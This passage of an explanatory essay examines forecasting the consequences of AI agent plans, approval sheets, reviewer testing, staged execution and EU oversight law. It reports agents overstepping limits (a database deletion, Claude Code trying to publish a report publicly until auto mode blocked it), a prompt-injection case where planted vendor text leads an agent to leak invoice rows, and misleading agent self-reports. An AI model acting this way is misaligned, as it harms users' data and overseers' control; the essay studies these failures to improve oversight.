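The laptop mistake caused the duplicates, but the swapped state file made the cleanup destructive. Terraform can also preview a destroy command. A preview using the old state file would have listed the production database, but Grigorev doesn't mention reading one. In his timeline he calls the command "auto-approve", an option that skips Terraform's usual request for confirmation. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

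The incident therefore doesn't count against Terraform's forecasts. The one Grigorev looked at was a useful warning, because its contents were absurd to someone who knew the system. But the incident does show that replacing a predictor's input should cancel any trust based on the earlier input. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, and he now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also restores a backup each night and runs a query on it, which tests whether he could undo a deletion.

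### Two proposals for stronger assurance

Tests on sample cases always leave some doubt about the next case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes replacing them, where possible, with a quantitative guarantee. This approach has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model needn't describe the whole world, but it should include every future effect relevant to the specification, and preferably err on the side of including too many.

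For the account deletion, the world model could be a formal description of the database, including its deletion rules and triggers. Someone would have to think of the invoices to write a specification such as "no invoice may disappear." The specification "nothing may change outside the accounts table" would protect them even if nobody had thought of them, because it forbids every change it doesn't explicitly allow. The verifier would find that the CASCADE rule violates it and reject the plan.

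The guarantee holds only for the world model. If the description omits a trigger, the invoices can still disappear even though the proof is valid. People would have to justify the model by testing it against the real system, which brings back the problem of untested cases. Including every possible effect is also difficult when a plan involves people, because a model that allows for any reply a customer might send to an email could rule out sending email at all. The approach looks most promising for databases, file permissions and other systems with exact rules. The British research agency ARIA began funding work in this direction in 2024, but the general framework is still a research program.

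Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different approach in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would be a separate model, without goals of its own, that explains and predicts instead of acting. One use would be as a guardrail. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would calculate the probability of various harms and allow or block the action according to a risk tolerance that people had set.

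Such a predictor would have no incentive to get the plan approved, which removes one reason for a forecast to be too favorable. If it represented its uncertainty well, it could also give the deletion a high probability of harm simply because it lacked the database's rules. But it might then block a lot of harmless work, as Caper's approver did when given predicted effects. Using a separate predictor also doesn't supply missing facts or remove the selection bias that comes from revising a plan until it passes. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

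Such probabilities would be hard to validate by experience. If the guardrail allows actions with a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, then by the rule of three, confirming that rate takes about 3,000 allowed actions without harm, and someone has to check for harm after each. For a catastrophe with a tolerated risk of one in a million, it takes about three million. No company could run that many tests, so confidence in a risk that low would have to come mainly from understanding how the predictor works.

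## Presenting the forecast and deciding on the plan

An accurate forecast protects the invoices only if the person reading it notices the loss and rejects the plan. No published trial seems to have measured how often people do this when they judge a language-model agent's plan by its simulated outcomes. He and Lim proposed this kind of review without testing it, and Yan's participants saw only the immediate effect of each action. The other evidence is indirect because it comes from people who reviewed single actions, plans without forecasts, or finished work.

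In older military research, people were better at accepting an agent's correct plans and rejecting its incorrect ones when the agent was more transparent, according to the trade publication Military Embedded Systems. In a related project, a small ground robot's display used icons to show the robot's plans and their projected outcomes. Those agents did a much narrower range of work than a coding agent does.

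### Stating the consequence of one action

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a forecast. In its main example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so, as with the account deletion, a reviewer who sees only the request can't see the harm.

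Eighty volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. The two fullest displays contained the same facts. One listed them in time order, and the other combined them into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The second display left the reviewer to decide whether that consequence was acceptable.

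| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence cut unsafe approvals by another 8 percentage points, but this estimate is very uncertain. After adjustment, the 95 percent interval ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests both with and without the stated consequence. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too compressed for such cases.

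All the statements in this experiment were correct. In a separate test, the program meant to supply them detected 89 percent of violations. If reviewers refuse 76 percent of the violations it detects and none of the others, the program and reviewers together would stop about 68 percent of all violations. Reviewers would also refuse many harmless requests. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe, the refusal rates from the experiment would mean that reviewers refused about 76 unsafe requests and 1,400 harmless ones in every 10,000. But reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably behave differently, and might approve more of everything.

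### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whole plans without forecasts. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, with an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

About half of the participants couldn't edit the plans. Averaged across the reported results, they trusted 87 percent of both the sound plans and the flawed ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to them, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent completed one of the three tasks 78 percent of the time without help, despite a flawed plan. But another flawed plan never worked unless someone changed it, and about 84 percent of these participants still trusted it.

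The plan that never worked put two currency trades in one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the trades. To spot the fault, a reviewer had to apply that limit to a plan that looked sensible, as with the CASCADE rule. A forecast that only one trade would go through would have made the fault much easier to see.

Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Between 10 and 13 percent of those who could edit the currency plan ended up with both trades done. People also made sound plans worse by editing them. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate was 89 to 95 percent when people had to accept the plan as written and 75 to 82 percent when they could change it. An approver who dislikes a plan may therefore do better choosing an alternative that already has a forecast.

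### More confidence, the same errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of a web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, a long list of steps with summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

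The second study compared three shorter summaries. People spotted 39 percent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a cited explanation, and 65 percent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The questions differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This matters for plan approval because a plan mostly describes a process.

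For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted the requirement. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

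| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages also imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new interface didn't help them catch more errors. They made two more correct judgments with it because they rejected fewer right answers.

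The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the marks by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. When the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. A forecast written by the planning agent could easily reassure an approver in the same way.

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better as the displays showed more information. The statements in those displays were correct and included no verdict, which may explain the difference. Two small studies of different tasks aren't enough to confirm that, but they are a good reason to leave check marks and risk ratings off a forecast.

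### Checking the wrong thing

Reviewers can also be busy and confident without examining the part that is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect but still passed the supplied checks. The instructions said that those checks covered only basic functionality.

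Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. The researchers traced where each review ended:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The person relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| The person made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The person tested for a different problem | 5 |
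| The person produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| The person recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| The person fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not. One participant who had relied on the supplied checks said that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

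These people were reviewing finished code, so we can't apply the 39 percent to plans. The table still supports using forecasts. The largest group of failures came from people who made an effort but didn't know where to look, and a forecast that mentioned the lost invoices would show them. But if a clear forecast omitted the invoices, they would have even less reason to look.

### A one-page approval sheet

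An approval sheet for the account deletion could look like this, with invented figures. In this example, the agent has already rehearsed the plan on a copy of the database.

| Part of the sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Delete customer accounts that nobody has used for two years." |
| Decision | May the agent permanently delete 1,950 invoices along with these accounts? Approve, choose the alternative, or refuse. |
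| Intended effect | Deletes 412 accounts last used before December 5, 2024. |
| Side effects | Deletes 1,950 invoices and 538 saved addresses, because a database rule removes them with their accounts. |
| What cannot be undone | The plan's backup restores all 412 accounts but none of the invoices or addresses. The nightly backup may contain them, but nobody has tested it. |
| Observed | The row counts above and the result of restoring the backup, on a copy made at 6:00 this morning. No other table changed. |
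| Only predicted | No former customer will ask for an old account. |
| What the predictor could not see | Logins since 6:00. How long the law requires the company to keep these invoices. Whether the accounting software needs them. |
| Alternative | Mark the 412 accounts as closed and delete nothing. On the copy, one command reversed this completely. |
| Stop and ask again if | The live database has a different number of inactive accounts, the changes in any table differ from this sheet, or a command fails. |

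The invoices appear three times on the sheet, first in the question the approver has to answer, then with their number and cause, and finally among the effects that cannot be undone. An engineer who doubts the number of invoices should be able to open the rule and the table-by-table comparison from the sheet.

The loss has to be on the sheet itself, not behind a link. Participants in the *Foresee* study valued previews but didn't necessarily open them. *Foresee* recommends a short, visible statement that connects the present choice to the later loss, and recommends labelling that loss as hypothetical so that people don't think it has already happened.

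Separating observed effects from predicted ones helps the reader more than a single confidence score does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a probability is of little use if people can't tell whether it concerns the facts, the risk of the action or the reliability of the plan. "97 percent confident" could mean any of these. It is clearer to give the probability of a specific event that somebody can later check, such as "a 5 percent chance that a former customer asks for an account within a year."

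The row on what the predictor could not see keeps the approver from assuming that an effect missing from the forecast won't happen. Wu and colleagues instruct their model approver not to treat the lack of an observed network or credential effect as proof that a command is safe, and human approvers need the same warning. For example, "No other table changed" describes only a copy of one database, so the plan could still cause problems in the accounting software.

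The best time to show the sheet is after the agent has prepared everything and before it deletes anything. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, students who wanted no interruptions during a file search still wanted to confirm an email before the agent sent it. Almost all of them disliked the task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Some were surprised to find a new file in their folder, so even small side effects belong on the sheet.

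The sheet shows only one alternative because each additional option takes effort to compare. This limit is a judgment, and no study has tested the layout.

### How a poor sheet hides the invoices

A poor sheet for the same plan could be shorter and look more professional:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Inactive accounts identified | ✓ 412 |
| Backup created | ✓ |
| Trial run completed without errors | ✓ |
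| Related records cleaned up automatically | ✓ |
| Overall risk | Low (97% confidence) |

Every entry is true except the risk rating. The invoices are in the fourth row, under "related records", where the check mark makes deleting them look like routine cleanup. The backup exists but covers the wrong table, and the trial run finished without errors because deleting the invoices doesn't trigger one.

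The steps are also in a sensible order, which is what reassured many of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants. A sheet can fail in the opposite way by listing all 2,900 deleted rows, so that the first invoice appears on page nine. Both versions come from the same trial run as the good sheet, so a company that pays for accurate forecasts can still lose the benefit by summarizing them badly.

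As a safeguard, the system could ask the approver to write down the plan's most serious permanent effect before it enables the approve button. The answer is obvious from the good sheet, but an approver reading the poor one would find nothing to write and might then ask about the related records. Nobody seems to have tested this for agent plans, and people could learn to type the same answer every time.

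### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company can measure how well its approvers do by occasionally giving them a plan with a known fault. The system must send that plan to an isolated copy, so that nothing happens if someone approves it. Anthropic took the same precaution when it showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command. The company also needs sound plans for comparison, because the overall rejection rate reveals very little. Suppose three reviewers each see 20 faulty and 20 sound plans:

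| Reviewer | Faulty plans refused | Sound plans refused | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 40% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| C | 19 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 85% |

A and B refuse plans equally often, but B refuses faulty and sound plans at the same rate, so it provides no useful screening. C refuses nearly every faulty plan but also blocks most of the useful work. A refusal should count as a detection only if the reviewer names the planted fault. If four of the 14 faulty plans A refused were refused because of a badly named file, A's detection rate is 50 percent, not 70.

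Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 14 of 20 planted faults detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. Detecting 70 of 100 would narrow the range to 60 to 79 percent, so it makes sense to judge a team as a whole before judging individuals. The average also depends heavily on which faults the company plants, because some are harder than others. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 75 percent of the defects in one task and 8 percent in another.

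The test should include faults that the sheet displays and faults that it omits or misstates. For the second kind, the sheet might claim that the invoices are safe while the linked database rule shows that they aren't. Hossain and colleagues call for an experiment with deliberately wrong summaries, since their own participants saw only correct ones. The two detection rates combine as follows:

P(stopped) = s × d + (1 − s) × u

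Here s is the share of harmful plans whose harm the sheet displays, d is the detection rate for displayed harms, and u is the detection rate for the rest. In the earlier invented example, the predictor foresees the harm in 80 percent of harmful plans and the sheet displays 90 percent of those harms, so s is 0.72. If d is 0.7 and u is 0.1, reviewers stop about 53 percent of harmful plans. Raising d to 0.9 would increase that to about 68 percent, while doubling u would add only about 3 points. If reviewers miss displayed harms, the company should first examine the sheet and how many plans each person reviews. If they catch the displayed harms but miss the others, a better predictor will probably help more than telling reviewers to be careful.

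Timing also affects the result. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The finding still suggests that a test soon after a known mistake would overstate ordinary vigilance. Planted plans should arrive at irregular intervals, after a run of sound ones. If one plan in 20 is planted, someone who reviews five plans a day would see a planted one about every four working days and would need about 80 working days to see 20 of them.

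Feedback may help people fix hidden defects. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. They made extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may account for some of the gain.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring time, mental load and recovery as well as detection. Time could be a more useful warning sign than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, but their confidence hardly differed. A company could look for reviews that are much shorter than the reviewer's usual ones. A minimum reading time would be a poor substitute, because people can leave the sheet open while they do something else.

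## Supervising execution and assigning responsibility

An approved plan can still go wrong while it runs. The database may have changed since the forecast, or the agent may do something the plan didn't mention. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plan to Action* that a coding agent's plan is usually only advisory. The model chooses each action based on everything in its context, and the plan may lose influence as error messages and file contents accumulate.

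Researchers examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix bugs, with four models that are now old. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the code, and check the fix. Three of the four models tended to skip the second phase. When the researchers moved that phase to after the fix, the fourth model still reproduced the bug before fixing it. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

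Some departures from the plan were useful. Two models often ran the project's existing tests, which is good practice even though the plan didn't include it. Stopping an agent at every departure would therefore block some good work.

Liu and colleagues score how closely a run follows its plan:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur, and order is the share that occur in the right sequence. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. Suppose an agent carries out all four steps of the account deletion in order and then deletes the backup too. Coverage and order are both 1, fidelity is 4 ÷ 5, and the score is 0.93. The score is meant for studying bug fixes, not protecting data, but its high value despite the deleted backup shows why a supervisor should compare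 effects instead of counting steps.

A departure can start with an ordinary failure. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Code couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The agent was still pursuing the user's goal, but in a way the user would probably have refused.

### Keeping execution within the approval

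A company could supervise an approved plan as follows. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole.

1. Bind the approval to a scope that software can check: the exact version of the plan and code, the systems and tables the agent may change, a maximum for each change, and an expiry time. The permission system enforces these limits.
2. Just before the start, check that the facts behind the forecast still hold, such as the deletion rules and the number of inactive accounts.
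3. Divide the plan into stages, each with its own forecast, and compare the recorded effects with that forecast before the next stage begins.
4. Pause if they don't match, and ask the approver again if the plan or its expected effects have to change.
5. Run irreversible steps last, each with a fresh forecast.

When an action is paused, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding only the other actions that depend on it, and checking them against current conditions before they run. This works well when the paused action is merely waiting for permission. But an unexplained mismatch between predicted and actual results suggests that the predictor or its inputs are wrong, so the forecasts for the other actions may be wrong too. It is then safer to stop the whole plan until someone has found the cause.

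### A staged release with numbers

Suppose an online shop handles 20,000 checkouts a day, and 2 percent of payments fail. An agent has written a new checkout page that is forecast to keep the failure rate at 2 percent. The approver lets the agent release the page to 1 percent of customers on the first day, 10 percent on the second and 50 percent on the third, before everyone gets it.

Failures vary by chance, so each stage of the release needs a limit. At each stage, the limits below have about a 2 percent chance of pausing a page that works as forecast. The last two columns give the chance of pausing a faulty page.

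| Customers | Checkouts | Failures forecast | Pause at | If 3% of payments fail | If 10% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 4 | 9 | 15% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 40 | 54 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 230 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The first day almost always catches a badly broken page but usually misses a rise from 2 to 3 percent. By the end of the second day, the chance of having caught the smaller fault is about 83 percent. On average, about 36 additional payments would fail before the pause, compared with 200 if the shop had switched every customer at once and checked after a day. The cost is two or three days' delay and about a 6 percent chance of pausing a sound release at some stage. (These figures treat payments as independent. An outage at a bank would break that assumption and could trigger a pause that has nothing to do with the new page.)

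Other effects need exact limits. If the page is forecast to write only to the orders table, a single change to another table should stop the release.

Each stage also has to be compared with the original forecast, not just with the stage before it. If the shop accepted an increase of 0.3 percentage points from one stage to the next, the failure rate could rise from 2 to 2.9 percent in three stages without triggering a pause. Small additions to the plan can build up in the same way, so the scope should limit their total as well as the size of each one.

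The plan's last step deletes the old page's payment data, which the shop would need to go back to that page. The agent should wait to do this until the new page has served everyone for, say, a week. By then the original forecast is at least ten days old, and a colleague may have started using the old data for refunds, so the agent prepares a new forecast and the person decides again whether to approve the deletion.

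### How often people interrupt

Software can make most of these comparisons, but people also watch agents and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

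More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but Anthropic also gives other possible reasons for the difference. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and new users who approved every action, as the default settings then required, had less need to interrupt.

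The 9 percent also doesn't show how often people would catch a harmful action. In a model's classification of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Other reasons included people wanting to take the next step themselves. None of the five reasons listed is specifically about preventing damage.

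Later figures are lower. *SWE-chat* (April 2026) studies real coding sessions and finds that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users corrected the agent far more often after it had finished, following nearly half of all prompts. Correcting it afterwards is fine if it has named a function badly, but useless if it has deleted invoices.

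In *SWE-chat*, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that, on complex tasks, the agent asked more often than users interrupted. Because these findings conflict, a supervisor shouldn't count on an agent to stop itself.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures who makes decisions rather than how often people interrupt. Users made about 70 percent of decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of decisions about how to do it. A prompt set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default, so the share of sessions without manual approval has probably grown, and the February figures may no longer describe typical use.

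Developers seem to know that watching an agent isn't always enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 percent said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, but 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

### When a stop comes too late

The damage an agent can do before someone stops it depends on its speed:

damage before the stop = speed × (time to notice + time to react)

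If the agent deletes 50 accounts a second, all 412 inactive accounts are gone in about eight seconds. A person who needs ten seconds to notice the mistake and press the stop button would be too late to save any of them. If the agent instead deletes 50 accounts and waits for a comparison, the loss is limited to those 50 accounts and about 240 invoices.

A database transaction is better still. The agent makes the deletion provisionally, a program counts the changes in every table, and the database makes them permanent only if the counts match the forecast. Emails and payments usually can't be made provisionally, so every check on them has to happen before the agent sends them.

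Stopping suddenly can also cause harm. If an agent stops halfway through moving customers to a new system, some of them may end up in neither the old system nor the new one. The plan should therefore mark the points where it is safe to stop, and the agent should continue to the next one unless continuing would do more damage than stopping immediately.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will require a safe way to stop some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

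- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Being aware of over-reliance doesn't prevent it, and it can cause a large share of errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

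The article covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as biometric identification, recruitment and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that deletes a shop's inactive accounts normally would not.

These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that it postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, and Article 14 is in section 2. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028, for the products in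 Annex I. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

### Would approving a forecast be enough?

One reading of Article 14 favors a company that has a person approve each of a high-risk agent's plans after reading a forecast of its consequences. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says the article requires that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Refusing a plan is a decision not to use the system's output, and a good forecast helps the person understand that output. Article 14 also lets oversight vary with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

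On the stricter reading, "in use" means that a person must be able to monitor the system and stop it while it works, whereas plan approval comes before the work starts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says that agents may need review of their actions afterwards, monitoring and intervention as the actions happen, and continuous monitoring of the system, but it doesn't list advance approval. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, approving a plan puts a person in the loop, which isn't the same as oversight.

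The stricter reading fits the text better when a person only approves the plan. Someone who doesn't watch the execution can't notice an anomaly or press a stop button. The company would have a much better case if the person could also follow the comparisons at each stage, knew what information the predictor lacked, and had a stop procedure that worked in time. The person would still have to guard against relying too much on the forecast, which is itself the output of an AI system if a model generated it.

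Human oversight can't make up for a bad predictor. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act has separate requirements for risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, and that Article 14 particularly concerns the risks that remain after those requirements are applied.

Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It suggests that regulators ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells coding agents and benefits from lighter rules, but its advice is compatible with Article 14, which doesn't mention approving each action.

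### Blame without control

A person can have the authority to stop a system without having much control over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the system as a program that sometimes consults a person, and classifies arrangements by how far the person's answers can change the result. A consultation is "real" only if different answers can lead to different results, and being able to halt the program doesn't count.

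The paper's example is a route planner. A driver who is shown one route to accept or reject does "trivial monitoring". Choosing among several routes is an "endpoint action", and working out the route with the program over many exchanges is an "involved interaction". By this standard, someone who can only approve or refuse a single plan does trivial monitoring, however good the forecast is. If they can choose between two plans, the approval becomes an endpoint action.

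Chiodo and colleagues think the words "effective" and "meaningful" in European law rule out relying on trivial monitoring alone, and they favor involved interaction. But they classify oversight by what a person can choose, not by what the person knows. An approver who can only say no can still save the invoices if the forecast is accurate, while one who chooses among five plans may lose them if none of the five forecasts mentions them.

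Responsibility also becomes harder to trace as the approver gets more involved. If an approver has changed a plan in ten places and the invoices disappear, it may be impossible to tell which change or agent response caused the loss. When the approver only says yes or no, the decision is easy to trace, so the approver is also easy to blame.

Chiodo and colleagues use a fatal crash in March 2018 to show how this can happen. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of a self-driving test car to take over if anything went wrong. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes when its sensors detected a pedestrian crossing the road, 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react.

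The employee was looking down, allegedly at a phone, and could have seen the pedestrian without a warning by watching the road. But Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave the employee almost nothing to do. Prosecutors charged the employee and not the company. An article in the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, argues more generally that the law can't order people to be alert at exactly the moment a usually reliable system fails.

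An approver who was given a forecast that left out the invoices is in a weaker position than that driver, who could at least look at the road. Holding the approver responsible because their name is on the approval would protect whoever supplied the forecast and would not improve the next one.

### Sharing responsibility for a wrong forecast

Responsibility could instead go to whoever had the information and the power to prevent the loss. The table applies this principle to the approver, the operator (the company that runs the agent) and the predictor's developer. The principle is a proposal about fairness, not a statement of current law.

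| How the invoices were lost | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The predictor had the CASCADE rule and was working within its tested domain, but missed the loss | The predictor's developer |
| The operator supplied old settings or used the predictor outside its tested domain | The operator |
| The forecast clearly showed the loss, and an approver with enough time and training accepted it | The approver |
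| The forecast showed the loss on page nine, or the approver had two minutes to read it | The operator |
| The agent left the approved plan and no control stopped it | The operator, and perhaps the agent's developer |

A loss often has several causes. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases about workers who got mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Under the same rule, if investigators attributed 60 percent of the risk behind a $100,000 loss to the predictor's developer, 30 percent to the operator and 10 percent to the approver, the three would owe $60,000, $30,000 and $10,000 respectively.

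Exposure to asbestos is easier to estimate than how much a missing database rule contributed to harm, so the percentages would be open to dispute. Dividing liability by percentage is also hard on victims, who lose part of their compensation if one party can't pay. Parliament reversed this approach for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. A similar rule for harm that agents cause to outsiders would leave the companies to settle the shares among themselves. Employers usually have to pay for an employee's honest mistakes, so the approver's share would mostly fall on the operator.

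The EU has no liability law specifically for AI. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for one in February 2025, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised directive on defective products, under which courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. But the directive compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company that lost its own invoices would depend mainly on its contracts.

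In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. This could help a customer whose data an agent had leaked, but not the company that lost its invoices, which isn't a third party. Courts might also have to decide whether an action was unintended if someone had approved it after reading a forecast of the harm.

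Singapore's IMDA offers voluntary guidance instead. Its framework for agents tells organizations to make people meaningfully accountable and to divide responsibilities clearly among their own staff and with outside suppliers. For plan approval, a contract with the predictor's developer could name the kinds of plan the forecasts cover, the inputs the operator has to supply, and who pays if a forecast within those limits is wrong. The operator would also have to keep the forecast exactly as the approver saw it, the predictor's inputs, and the comparison from each stage, because nobody could tell which row of the table applied without them.
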